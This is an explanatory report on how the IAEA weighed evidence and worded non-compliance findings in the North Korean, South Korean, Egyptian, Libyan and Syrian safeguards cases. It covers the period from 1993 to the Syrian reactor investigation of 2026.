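American satellite photographs showed two possible waste stores at Yongbyon. One was a building about 50 metres long. Early pictures showed two storeys and trenches running towards the Radiochemical Laboratory, but in later ones earth hid the lower storey. Early pictures of the other site showed a concrete structure with round and square holes, laid out like a waste site the agency knew near Baghdad. Later pictures showed soil and newly planted trees on top.

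Agency officials had visited the building in September 1992, before they received the pictures. They saw only one storey, and the building was under military control. On the same trip they visited another suspected waste site and concluded it was unrelated to nuclear work. A plausible lead could evidently be wrong, and the agency wanted samples from the ground.

North Korea refused further visits. On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested a special inspection, the first the agency had requested at an undeclared site. He also asked for operating and waste records and attached a list of the main inconsistencies.

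### What the Board saw and decided

The Board took up the request at its meeting of 22–25 February. It met in closed session because the evidence included confidential safeguards data. Experts from the Secretariat explained the inconsistencies in detail and showed the governors the satellite pictures. This was the first time the Board had seen American intelligence, according to *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015). North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake.

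Brazil, China, India and Russia had been reluctant to order a special inspection, but on 25 February the Board adopted resolution GOV/2636 without a vote. The Board took "serious note of the significant inconsistencies", declared access "essential and urgent" and asked Blix to report back within a month. Fischer (1997) writes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* that the images were good enough to convince the Board that the sites were probably waste stores.

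On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Blix replied that withdrawal required three months' notice and that the safeguards agreement still applied. The Board confirmed this on 18 March in GOV/2639, again without a vote.

On 1 April 1993, the Board found North Korea non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council (IAEA, *Resolution adopted by the Board on 1 April 1993*, GOV/2645, 1993). Findlay gives the vote as 28 to 2, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. On 11 May, the Security Council voted 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to call on North Korea to comply (UN Security Council, 1993).

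The Board found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing to admit inspectors. Blix's report to the Board listed the articles North Korea had breached by denying access to information and sites. The Board also found, under Article 19, that the agency was "not able to verify" the absence of diversion. The Board did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium or diverted it to weapons.

The finding against North Korea rested mainly on its open refusal of the special inspection, which was not in dispute. The laboratory evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a demand for access, but it did not have to prove that North Korea had a secret stockpile.

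The Secretariat worded its findings accordingly, saying that its analyses "suggest" several reprocessing runs and that it had "reason to believe" that the two sites held waste. In January 1993 it told North Korea that it could not exclude undeclared plutonium. Blix went a little further when he told the Security Council that the findings "point to the existence of plutonium which has not been declared".

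### North Korea's objections and the agency's answers

North Korea attributed some of the results to waste from the 1975 experiment having mixed with the newer waste, which would change the isotope ratios in a tank. It also argued that the agency had misjudged the irradiation of the fuel, because the arrangement of the control rods had made the reactor run unevenly.

Albright reports that some American and agency officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies if North Korea's description of the reactor was accurate. But old waste in a tank would not explain the residues in the glove boxes, and North Korea provided few operating records to support its account. Blix acknowledged that states often make mistakes in their initial reports. The agency had cleared up some minor inconsistencies with North Korea, but months of discussion had not resolved the major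 ones.

North Korea also objected to the special inspection. It insisted that the two sites were military and that the United States had fabricated the intelligence. In a letter of 16 March, its atomic energy minister, Choi Hak Gun, wrote that Blix had admitted the agency could make mistakes and had promised to look at the results again, but had gone to the Board before doing so.

The Secretariat answered that a military label did not exempt a site from inspection. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. It added that the analysis of samples and North Korea's own information had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore the pictures. This was a strong reply to the charge of fabrication, because the agency had found the first inconsistencies in material that North Korea had provided.

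The agency had a weaker answer to the charge of bias. Blix called the charge unfair, and the Board expressed "full confidence" in him and the Secretariat, but neither response gave North Korea an independent review of the measurements. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) records that in September 1993 North Korea demanded an apology, the withdrawal of the resolutions and action against the staff responsible. The agency then offered a separate scientific discussion of the inconsistencies. In 1994, the IAEA reported that no consultations had taken place since September 1993 and that it still had no access to the sites.

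### Why diplomats could follow the evidence

The governors could follow the evidence without knowing how to operate a laboratory instrument. North Korea had declared one reprocessing run, which implied one date and matching isotopes in the product and the waste. The laboratories found several dates, and the isotopes did not match. A sceptical governor could question each step separately, asking where the inspector had taken the swipe, how accurate the measurement was or whether the waste could have mixed. The dating relied on the decay rate of plutonium-241, which governors could look up in a textbook without relying on the agency.

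The photographs were even easier to understand, since anyone could compare a building with two visible storeys to the same building with one. But the governors had to trust the United States about when and where it had taken them. The laboratory results, which did not depend on American intelligence, gave the governors a reason to take the photographs seriously.

### How much plutonium existed

The isotope ratios could not show how much undeclared plutonium there was, because they are the same in a milligram of plutonium as in a kilogram. Blix told the Security Council that the analysis could not distinguish between grams and kilograms. Albright describes two scenarios that inspectors considered. If the undeclared plutonium came from the research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most. If it came from the larger reactor, it could have been several kilograms, close to the 8 kg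 the agency counts as a significant quantity.

Estimates of the larger figure relied on intelligence about the reactor. The reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989, long enough to remove at least half the core, or between 25 and 50 tonnes of fuel. From the isotopes in the agency's samples, Albright calculated that each tonne contained 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium. That gives about 7 to 14 kg if North Korea removed the fuel, but the samples could not show whether it had. The *NRDC Nuclear Notebook*, from an American environmental group, cites American estimates of 6 to 9 kg and foreign estimates of up to 24 kg.

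The agency had another chance to find out in 1994, when North Korea emptied the reactor. Inspectors wanted to test a few hundred fuel rods from known positions in the core to see whether the rods had been there since 1986. North Korea refused and instead offered rods from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from. By 2 June it had unloaded so much fuel that the agency declared the test impossible.

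Inspectors could still estimate all the plutonium the reactor has ever produced by measuring trace isotopes that build up in its graphite as neutrons pass through it (De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, 2021, *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*). They would need samples from inside the reactor.

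## South Korea and Egypt, 2004–2005: violations reported without a finding of non-compliance

A decade after the North Korean case, South Korea and Egypt admitted most of what inspectors asked them about and corrected their declarations. Both had broken their safeguards agreements, but the Board closed each case with a statement by its chair and found neither state in non-compliance. Earlier in 2004, it had found Libya in non-compliance, although Libya was also cooperating. Comparing the three cases helps show how serious a known violation must be before the Board calls it non-compliance.

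### South Korea's experiments

South Korea's additional protocol came into force in February 2004. In its first declaration under the protocol, sent to the agency on 23 August, the government disclosed that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium in 2000. It said it had not authorised the work and had learned of it only in June 2004. After three inspection trips, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei gave the Board a written report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

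The scientists had vaporised uranium metal and used lasers to separate out uranium-235, the isotope needed for a weapon. They started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2% and a peak of 77%. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The product contained roughly 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kg in a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

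South Korea had also failed to report older work. In the 1980s it made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal, a little of which was used in the laser experiments. In 1981 scientists irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium for 82 days in a research reactor in Seoul, and the following year they dissolved it to study how to separate plutonium. The irradiated uranium contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, while the IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg. Between 1979 and 1981 scientists also tried to enrich uranium chemically, but they raised the share of uranium-235 only to 0.72%, from the natural 0.71%.

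The agency had already found traces of the plutonium work in November 1997, when it detected two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the reactor's hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material). The sampling technique was new there, so the agency treated the result with caution. When the agency raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment the following March.

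The agency had less success with the laser laboratory. South Korea refused requests to visit in December 2002 and April 2003. These refusals were not in themselves violations, because the agency had requested the visits as voluntary "transparency" measures. In March 2004 South Korea let inspectors in but did not allow them to take environmental samples, and it continued to insist, incorrectly, that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

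Inspectors checked South Korea's admissions by measuring the enriched product, and found an average enrichment of about 10%. A computer model of the equipment, as South Korea had described it, gave enrichment levels consistent with the declared ones. But the agency could not confirm how much uranium metal South Korea had made, because South Korea had dismantled the laboratories in 1994. It also had no explanation for why material that supposedly came from a Korean mine was depleted uranium, which does not occur in nature.

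ElBaradei called the failures to report "a matter of serious concern". He added that the quantities "have not been significant" and that there was no indication that the experiments had continued.

### Egypt's undeclared material

The Egyptian case began when safeguards staff noticed scientific publications in which current and former officials of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority described nuclear work that Egypt had not declared. The IAEA raised this with Egypt in September 2004 and sent inspectors to the nuclear research centre at Inshas in October.

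According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, an article on ElBaradei's report of 14 February 2005, Egypt's first declaration in 1982 left out 67 kg of uranium tetrafluoride, which is one step away from the feedstock for enrichment. Egypt had also failed to declare 3 kg of uranium metal and about 9 kg of thorium compounds. Before 1982 it had used imported fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10% in experiments related to plutonium separation.

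More recently, between 1990 and 2003, Egyptian scientists irradiated small amounts of natural uranium in 16 experiments. They dissolved the uranium afterwards, a step towards extracting plutonium, but did not extract any. Egypt had also begun to build a pilot plant for separating plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. It tested the plant in 1987 with undeclared material but never finished it.

Egypt attributed its failures to "differing interpretations" of its safeguards obligations. ElBaradei reported that its "repeated failures" to declare material and facilities were "a matter of concern", but he did not use the word "serious", which he had used about South Korea. Before the Board met, SpaceWar quoted a diplomat who considered Egypt's work small in scale and not comparable even to South Korea's.

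ElBaradei was Egyptian, which made the Egyptian case sensitive. Findlay reports allegations that ElBaradei would be lenient, but also cites Olli Heinonen, then a senior safeguards official, as saying that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case. In his memoirs, ElBaradei attributed the problems to poor oversight and neglect. Some rooms at Inshas had stayed shut for a decade, and Egypt had tried to delay the first inspection so it could clean up.

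### How the Board responded

On 26 November 2004, the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, summarized its view of South Korea in a conclusion published by the IAEA (2004). The Board shared ElBaradei's "serious concern" but noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's cooperation and asked the Director General to report "as appropriate". The Board adopted no resolution and did not report South Korea to the Security Council. It dealt with Egypt in the same way in 2005.

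Libya's violations were of a different kind. In December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, after months of talks with the United States and Britain that the agency had not known about. It told the agency that it had spent more than a decade developing the ability to enrich uranium. It had also obtained documents for designing and building a nuclear weapon. Its supplier was an illicit network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan.

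ElBaradei reported in February 2004 that Libya had been "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. On 10 March, the Board found Libya in non-compliance. It praised Libya for the steps it was taking and had ElBaradei notify the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council's president responded with a statement welcoming Libya's cooperation.

### The wording of the reports

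Findlay, a former Australian diplomat, studied how the Secretariat describes violations, covering all eight states whose breaches it had reported to the Board by 2015. He analyzed the text of the agency's reports, consulted other documents, and interviewed current and former officials. By his approximate count, there were nearly 200 written reports, including one each on South Korea and Egypt. He could not cover them all, because more than half of those on North Korea were not public.

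Findlay found that before the Iranian case, people widely assumed that the Director General had to use the word "non-compliance" when he reported a violation. The word became politically charged in 2003, and the Secretariat's lawyers advised that the Director General did not have to use it. The Secretariat has avoided it since.

Findlay gives several practical reasons for reporting violations without calling them non-compliance. If the Director General accused a state of non-compliance and the Board disagreed, the agency's credibility would suffer. A milder report may also be enough to make a state cooperate. Using the term "non-compliance" could pressure the Board to involve the Security Council.

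The table follows Findlay's comparison of the Director General's wording with the Board's response.

| State and year of Board decision | Director General's wording | Board's response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | "non-compliance" | Resolution finding non-compliance |
| Romania, 1992 | "non-compliance", reportedly, in an oral report | Chair's statement using the term; reported for information |
| North Korea, 1993 | "non-compliance" | Resolution finding non-compliance |
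| Libya, 2004 | "breach" | Resolution finding non-compliance; reported for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | "failures to report", "serious concern" | Chair's statement, no finding |
| Egypt, 2005 | "repeated failures", "concern" | Chair's statement, no finding |
| Iran, 2005 | "breach" | Resolution finding non-compliance |
| Syria, 2011 | None of these terms | Resolution finding non-compliance |

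The Board found non-compliance in the cases where the Director General had reported a "breach", but not in those where he had reported only "failures". However, it found Syria in non-compliance without any such word from the Director General. The comparison also cannot show whether the wording influenced the governors, because ElBaradei knew the facts when he chose his words and may have used milder language for cases he thought were less serious.

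Findlay opposes standardising these terms because he thinks the cases differ too much. The Secretariat has, however, defined some of the language it uses about evidence. In its 2008 report on Libya, it called a state's account "consistent" if it agrees with the agency's findings and all other available information. An account is "not inconsistent" if nothing credible contradicts it but there is too little information to confirm it, so the Secretariat has less confidence in it. The Secretariat uses these phrases to tell governors how well the evidence supports a state's account. The Director General uses "breach" and "concern" to describe how seriously he takes a violation, and he may be certain of the facts in either case.

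### What separated the three cases

The amount of material, which the chair mentioned in her conclusion on South Korea, cannot fully explain why the cases were treated differently. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the Department of Safeguards during both investigations, points out in *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* that the quantities in Iran's undeclared experiments were also small. They included 1.6 kg of uranium hexafluoride for testing centrifuges and 30 kg of uranium metal. South Korea had made about five times as much uranium metal.

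Duration does not distinguish the cases that led to a finding of non-compliance from those that did not, either. South Korea's unreported activities spanned two decades, and Egypt's continued until about the time the agency started to investigate. Romania's violation did lead to a finding, although Findlay describes it as long past and already corrected when the Board reported it to the Security Council.

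Cooperation affected how the Board treated a state, but it did not prevent a finding of non-compliance. The Board found Libya in non-compliance but, because Libya was cooperating, had the case reported for information only. By May 2004, Libya was giving inspectors prompt access to every location they requested.

The evidence on concealment is harder to interpret. South Korea had denied using nuclear material in its laser programme. It had also misreported irradiated uranium, listing it in 1982 as still in the reactor after scientists had dissolved it, and in 1983 as unirradiated. Goldschmidt writes that some of South Korea's early actions could be interpreted as attempts at concealment, but he sees no grounds for concluding that it had a policy of concealing its work.

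A government's ignorance of violations does not excuse it from its obligations, but it makes a national weapons programme less likely. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that KAERI did not tell the science ministry about the enrichment until late June 2004, and suggests that KAERI thought it could hide such a small amount. South Korea told the IAEA that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser work, and the IAEA said it would investigate that claim further.

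The clearest difference is the purpose of the work. Libya had weapon designs and a secret enrichment programme supplied by a smuggling network, and the agency reported nothing comparable in South Korea or Egypt. Some observers were still more suspicious of South Korea. In Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), the physicist David Albright describes some of its uranium as "close to bomb-grade" and infers that someone wanted the capability to make nuclear weapons. The peak enrichment of 77% supports his concern about capability but is little evidence either way on whether the government wanted a bomb.

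Politics also played a part. South Korea was taking part in the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and Goldschmidt believes reporting the country to the Security Council would have been embarrassing. The Board had also not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more severe. Findlay says the American administration was divided, with some officials not wanting an important ally treated like Iran. Under Secretary of State John Bolton suggested a report to the Council could help show that South Korea was not seeking weapons. Others suspected he wanted a precedent for reporting Iran. At the Board meeting, the American ambassador argued that the violation did not merit a report to the Council.

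South Korea's treatment probably helped Egypt. Goldschmidt thinks the Board took the precedent into account and did not want to put Egypt in the same category as Iran.

The cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to isolate the factor that decided the outcome. A weapons purpose best explains the contrast with Libya, but political interests favored the same outcomes.

### Should the Board have fixed criteria?

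Goldschmidt argues that both South Korea and Egypt were clearly in non-compliance. He counts as clear cases any prolonged or deliberately concealed failure to declare nuclear material or activities, undeclared production of nuclear material, and obstruction of inspectors. He rejects the defence that Egyptian scientists had published some of their work. If publication were an excuse, a state with a secret programme could publish a paper somewhere and later call its failure to declare the work an oversight.

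Goldschmidt proposes that the Board treat every special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly says otherwise. He also proposes that the Board adopt new resolutions on South Korea and Egypt and report both to the Security Council for information. One objection is that the Secretariat might respond by moving awkward cases into its less detailed yearly report. Goldschmidt considers this unlikely, because the agency would lose credibility if it turned out to have played down a secret programme. He also argues that the Libyan case shows that a cooperative state has little to fear from a finding of non-compliance.

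John Carlson (2022) sets a higher threshold for non-compliance in *IAEA safeguards*. He defines diversion as the use of nuclear material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits. He treats non-compliance as a *material breach*, a violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. He reasons that the Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, so the term must mean something serious enough for the Council's attention.

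On this view, a failure to declare material starts an inquiry. The agency first presumes that the failure may be part of a plan to divert material, and the state has to show that it was not. The Board then considers the type and amount of material, how it could contribute to making a weapon, and whether there was weapons-related research. Carlson attributes the South Korean and Egyptian failures to problems such as poor training, weak regulation and misunderstanding.

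Carlson also proposes that the Board find diversion only if the evidence shows it is more likely than not, because international fact-finding normally uses this standard, the balance of probabilities. The Board cannot infer diversion just because it does not know what a state was doing. If a state blocks the agency's work, however, the Board can use paragraph 19 to find non-compliance without deciding whether diversion took place.

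This account fits the outcomes in all three states, but it still requires difficult judgements. Carlson writes that the Board would consider diversion the most likely explanation for some omissions, such as an undeclared enrichment facility. ElBaradei's report listed South Korea's failure to provide design information for its "enrichment facilities". These were small laboratories, and Carlson presumably means something larger, but his definition sets no minimum size.

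Findlay therefore prefers to leave the Board discretion. He thinks any criteria would depend on words such as "significant" and "intention", which an accused state would dispute. Small violations can also be early signs of large programmes. North Korea's failure to declare small amounts of material turned out to be a sign of a weapons programme, while South Korea's did not. Peter Jenkins, a former British governor whose argument Findlay reports, adds that a majority of the Board could use a precise definition as a reason to ignore a dangerous case that fell outside it. Jenkins would let the rules develop from precedents, as case law does.

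Findlay also objects that under Goldschmidt's plan, the Director General could avoid the automatic label by stating that a report was not about non-compliance. He also objects to reopening the two old cases, which he compares to trying someone twice for the same offence. But he agrees that the Board should report even minor or corrected cases of non-compliance to the Security Council for information.

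In November 2003, the agency's lawyers concluded that the Board can choose whether to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. Carlson disagrees, based on the negotiations over the model agreement. He argues that "may" in paragraph 19 lets the Board act when it cannot prove diversion, but does not let it withhold a report once it has found non-compliance. On his reading, a Board that does not want to involve the Council has a reason to avoid making the finding.

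States have still not agreed on a definition of non-compliance. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, notes that the agency's 2022 glossary describes it as a state's violation of its safeguards obligations. Read literally, this would cover South Korea and Egypt, but the glossary has no legal force. Alvira also warns that people can mistake a finding of non-compliance for proof of a secret weapons programme. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran a day after the Board found Iran non-compliant, and some reports linked the timing to the resolution. Libya's experience may therefore be a poor guide to the consequences of a finding for a less cooperative state.

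### What better evidence could have settled

South Korea had admitted enriching uranium and Egypt had admitted leaving material out of its declarations, so the main facts were hardly in dispute. The disagreement was about whether such violations were serious enough to count as non-compliance.

Even with more precise measurements, governors would still have had to decide how much weight to give a small, undeclared experiment with a sensitive technology. If South Korea had produced 0.8 grams of plutonium instead of 0.7, the amount would still have been only a ten-thousandth of a significant quantity.

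A machine-learning system trained to recognise non-compliance would need correctly labelled past cases, but Goldschmidt and Carlson disagree about how to label South Korea and Egypt. Developers could use the Board's own decisions as labels instead, but there are only a handful, and the system could learn the Board's political preferences along with its technical judgements.

Better evidence could have helped with narrower factual questions, such as who in the South Korean government knew about the experiments. Another such question was the source of the highly enriched uranium particles that the agency found in samples from Inshas, Egypt, in 2007 and 2008. Egypt suggested that they had arrived on contaminated containers used to transport radioisotopes. The agency had not identified the source when it stated in its annual report for 2008 that the issues it had raised in 2005 were "no longer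 outstanding". Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt*, saw no grounds to conclude that Egypt had deliberately evaded safeguards, but he criticised the Secretariat for closing the old issues without explaining how Egypt had resolved them or what the earlier samples had shown.

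## Syria: a destroyed building judged "very likely" to have been a reactor

Unlike South Korea and Egypt, which admitted most of their undeclared work, Syria denied that its largest undeclared project was nuclear. The project was a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, at a site the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, and it was gone by the time inspectors reached the site. In May 2011, the Secretariat concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, a new government gave inspectors the access they needed to check that judgement.

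### What inspectors had to work with

The agency received the allegation only in the spring of 2008. Its informants described a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, like the one at Yongbyon in North Korea. Such reactors run on natural uranium and are well suited to making plutonium. The informants alleged that North Korea had helped build the Syrian reactor, that it had not yet started up or received nuclear material, and that three other sites in the country were connected with it.

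Syria had cleared and levelled the site by the end of October 2007. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. The Director General set out the resulting evidence in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011).

Commercial satellite images from before the attack showed a building about the size of the Yongbyon reactor, once analysts allowed for the part below ground. Two member states supplied pictures taken shortly after the bombing, when the interior was exposed. Analysts identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. The agency bought its own radar image, which was consistent with these pictures as far as its resolution allowed. Another photograph suggested that Syria had added walls and roof sections to disguise the building's shape.

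Pumps at the river could deliver enough water to cool a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat, the same output as the Yongbyon reactor. A pipe ran from the building back to the river, downstream of the pumps, as a reactor's cooling system would require.

Syrian organisations had tried to buy pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite and barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation. Syria's atomic energy commission bought barite between 2002 and 2006 and stopped the remaining deliveries after the bombing.

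Inspectors' samples from the site contained many particles of chemically processed natural uranium. They also contained graphite and stainless steel, which were weaker evidence because the graphite particles were too small to test whether they were pure enough for a reactor, and the types of steel also had non-nuclear uses.

### Syria's explanation

Syria maintained that the building was a military installation related to missiles. It argued that the area lacked the reliable electricity and treated water a reactor would need, and that the country lacked the staff. It said that the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, that the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away, and that the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms.

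The Secretariat checked these claims against what it could observe. Syria did not connect the pumps to the treatment plant until after the attack, when it also removed sections of the pipe that returned water to the river. Inspectors found buried high-voltage equipment and saw all the river pumps running. The shipping documents for the barite listed its purpose as acid filtration, not hospital shielding. The shape and distribution of the uranium particles made it improbable that they came from munitions, although the Secretariat could not determine their origin.

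Syria also argued that it owed the agency no further information because the site was military and non-nuclear. The Secretariat replied, as it had to North Korea, that military sites are not exempt. Syria still did not provide documents, debris or access to the three other sites.

Syria cooperated more at a small research reactor elsewhere in the country, where inspectors had found unexpected uranium particles in 2008 and 2009. Its first explanations did not fit the samples. It later admitted unreported experiments with tens of grams of a uranium compound, and in April 2011 it let inspectors visit the plant that had supplied the uranium. The Secretariat found the new account "not inconsistent" with its results and moved the matter to routine inspections. Syria never gave the Secretariat the means to test its missile explanation for the Dair Alzour building in the same way.

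### How weak items add up

None of the evidence from Dair Alzour was conclusive, but several weak items can support a strong judgement. The effect of each item depends on how much more likely it would be if the building were a reactor than if it were something else:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the finding if a reactor ÷ chance of the finding if not)

Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst starts with a 10% chance that a secret building is a reactor, or odds of 1 to 9. A finding that is four times as likely if the building is a reactor as if it is not raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. Two more findings of the same strength raise them to 64 to 9, or about 88%.

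This multiplication works only if the findings are independent, meaning that whether the analyst assumes the building is a reactor or assumes it is not, learning one finding does not change the chance of the others. If the three findings come from three governments repeating the same informant, they count as one finding, and the chance stays at 31%.

The images of Dair Alzour were only partly independent of one another. The agency's own radar image helped guard against forgery by a member state, but it showed the same ruins as the other pictures, so analysts who misread a structure in one could easily misread it in another. A member state had also released photographs of an alleged reactor vessel with the original accusation. The agency used these photographs to estimate that the core had 843 fuel channels, but because they came with the accusation, they could not independently confirm it.

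The uranium and the pipes added more because a forged photograph would not put uranium particles in the agency's own samples or connect a building to a river. The uranium could have come from contamination, and the agency could have misunderstood the water system, but it would have taken several unrelated errors to produce the whole pattern. However, the analysts all knew what they were looking for, and that expectation could have influenced how they interpreted every item.

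Some of the evidence hardly helped to distinguish a reactor from a missile building. The Secretariat noted the stable ground, the sparse population and the nearby river, but plenty of places have all three. The bulldozing of the site was also weak evidence, because a government might do the same to a secret missile plant. The cooling system deserves much more weight because it fitted a reactor and contradicted Syria's account of the pumps. The Secretariat also needed features that pointed specifically to a reactor, because even if the missile story was false, the building could have had some third purpose.

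### From "alleging" to "very likely"

The Secretariat took almost three years to state its own view. In November 2008, the Director General reported that the building's features and water supply resembled those of a reactor site, but he did not rule out a non-nuclear use. The IAEA's reports of August 2009 and February 2010 still referred to "information alleging" that the building had been a reactor, although by February 2010 the Secretariat considered that the uranium particles pointed to possible nuclear activities at the site.

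In May 2011, the Director General, Yukiya Amano, stopped describing the reactor claim as an allegation and reported the agency's own assessment that the building was very likely a reactor. He did so because the evidence had grown, and also because Syria had not discussed the building in substance since June 2008 and the Secretariat had little reason to expect more information. Nuclear Engineering International quoted Amano as calling the conclusion the agency's "best assessment" based on the information it had.

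The report used different wording for different questions:

| Question | Wording in May 2011 |
|---|---|
| Was the destroyed building a reactor? | "very likely" |
| Was the site for assembling, storing or launching missiles? | "unlikely" |
| Did the uranium come from the munitions or drift in through the air? | "low probability" |
| Was there enough electrical infrastructure for a reactor? | "possibly sufficient" |
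| Was the barite for shielding nuclear facilities? | "cannot exclude the possibility" |
| What were the three other sites for? | No assessment, for lack of information |

Governors could tell from the wording which conclusions the Secretariat considered firmer, but not how firm they were. American intelligence assessments define "very likely" as a probability of 80–95%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines it as 90–100%. The IAEA gave no scale, so one governor could take the phrase to mean a one in five chance of error and another a one in a hundred chance.

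The Secretariat could have given a probability range for "very likely", or at least a minimum. A precise figure would have been hard to defend, because nobody had a set of similar bombed buildings, some reactors and some not, from which to measure how often each clue appears. On any ordinary reading, "very likely" meets the standard Carlson proposes for diversion, which is more likely than not. But a governor who wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt could not tell whether the evidence was strong enough.

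The Secretariat wrote in a footnote that absolute proof of compliance or non-compliance is impossible, and that it must draw "reasonable" inferences from all available information. It did not explain there how probable a conclusion must be for an inference to be reasonable.

### The Board's decision

On 9 June 2011, the Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria non-compliant and report it to the Security Council. The alleged reactor had never operated, so the breach was building it without telling the agency or giving it the design information. The Board's finding referred to the construction of a reactor without the words "very likely". The Board thus treated a probable fact as established, and did not state what probability it required.

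Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that a site that no longer existed posed no threat to international peace and security. Russia was objecting more to involving the Security Council than to the technical assessment. Under Article XII.C of the Statute, a report does not depend on a current threat. The Council took no action.

When the Board returned to the case in September 2026, Iran (2026) objected more directly to the evidence, arguing that the agency's conclusions should not rest solely on information from third parties, satellite imagery or uncorroborated inferences. The 2011 assessment did rely heavily on information from foreign governments, especially about the building's interior. But it also drew on the agency's own samples, its observations of the pumps and images it had obtained itself, so Iran's description fits only part of the case.

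Iran's argument that the Israeli attack had made verification harder was better supported. In his 2011 report, Amano regretted that governments had not shared their information sooner and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts.

### A body that states its standard

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria were more open about how sure they had to be. In 2018, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decided that the organisation should identify who was responsible for such attacks. It set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which explained in its first report, in April 2020, that it would reach a conclusion if there were "reasonable grounds to believe" it. Other international fact-finding bodies use the same standard, which is lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

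The team applied this standard to three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 and concluded that the Syrian air force had carried them out, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In January 2023, the team applied it to the 2018 chlorine attack in Douma, which killed 43 people.

The OPCW's "reasonable grounds to believe" is a threshold that a finding has to pass, whereas the IAEA's "very likely" describes how confident the Secretariat was about one building. Readers of the OPCW reports can therefore ask whether the evidence in each case met the same threshold, but readers of the IAEA report cannot tell whether "likely" would have been enough for the Secretariat to declare a breach. The OPCW phrase is no more numerical than the IAEA's, and Syria and Russia still rejected the team's findings.

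### What inspectors found in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, while Assad was still in power, inspectors took samples at the three sites allegedly connected with Dair Alzour. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that they found many particles of processed natural uranium at one site, some of them consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. The finding strengthened the case for a link to nuclear work but did not show what the bombed building had been.

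Syria's new government provided the decisive evidence when it notified the agency of an undeclared site on 17 July 2026. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, visited the site in August. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the hidden material. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) says American officials had reportedly identified the material as yellowcake, a refined uranium ore, but the inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal.

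Of this, 55 tonnes were in fuel rods. The Yongbyon reactor holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had roughly enough for a full core in a reactor of that size. Inspectors also visited a store of graphite related to the project, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026).

At Dair Alzour, excavation exposed cooling infrastructure that the agency called "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor". The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) quotes this from the Director General's confidential report of September 2026. The agency could now explain the three sites it had been unable to assess in 2011. One was for uranium conversion or fuel fabrication. The other two stored construction materials, and Syria had planned to reprocess spent fuel at one of those two.

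News accounts differ on how firmly the agency now describes the building. Murphy (2026) wrote in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that the agency had confirmed a reactor under construction. Eight days later, Murphy (2026) wrote in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* that it had confirmed that a reactor was "very likely". The first account fits the quoted passages better, because the agency stated that it was "able to establish" that Syria had failed to report nuclear facilities, including the reactor.

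The new evidence supports the 2011 judgement. The fuel matters most because inspectors could examine it directly, without relying on anyone's interpretation of the ruins. The Nordic and Baltic states (2026) told the Board that the report confirmed the earlier findings. On 9 September 2026, the Board ended the finding of non-compliance by consensus.

The outcome cannot show what probability "very likely" stood for, because judgements made with 80% and 99% confidence would both usually turn out to be right. Only a long record of similar assessments could distinguish them, and the agency has made too few.

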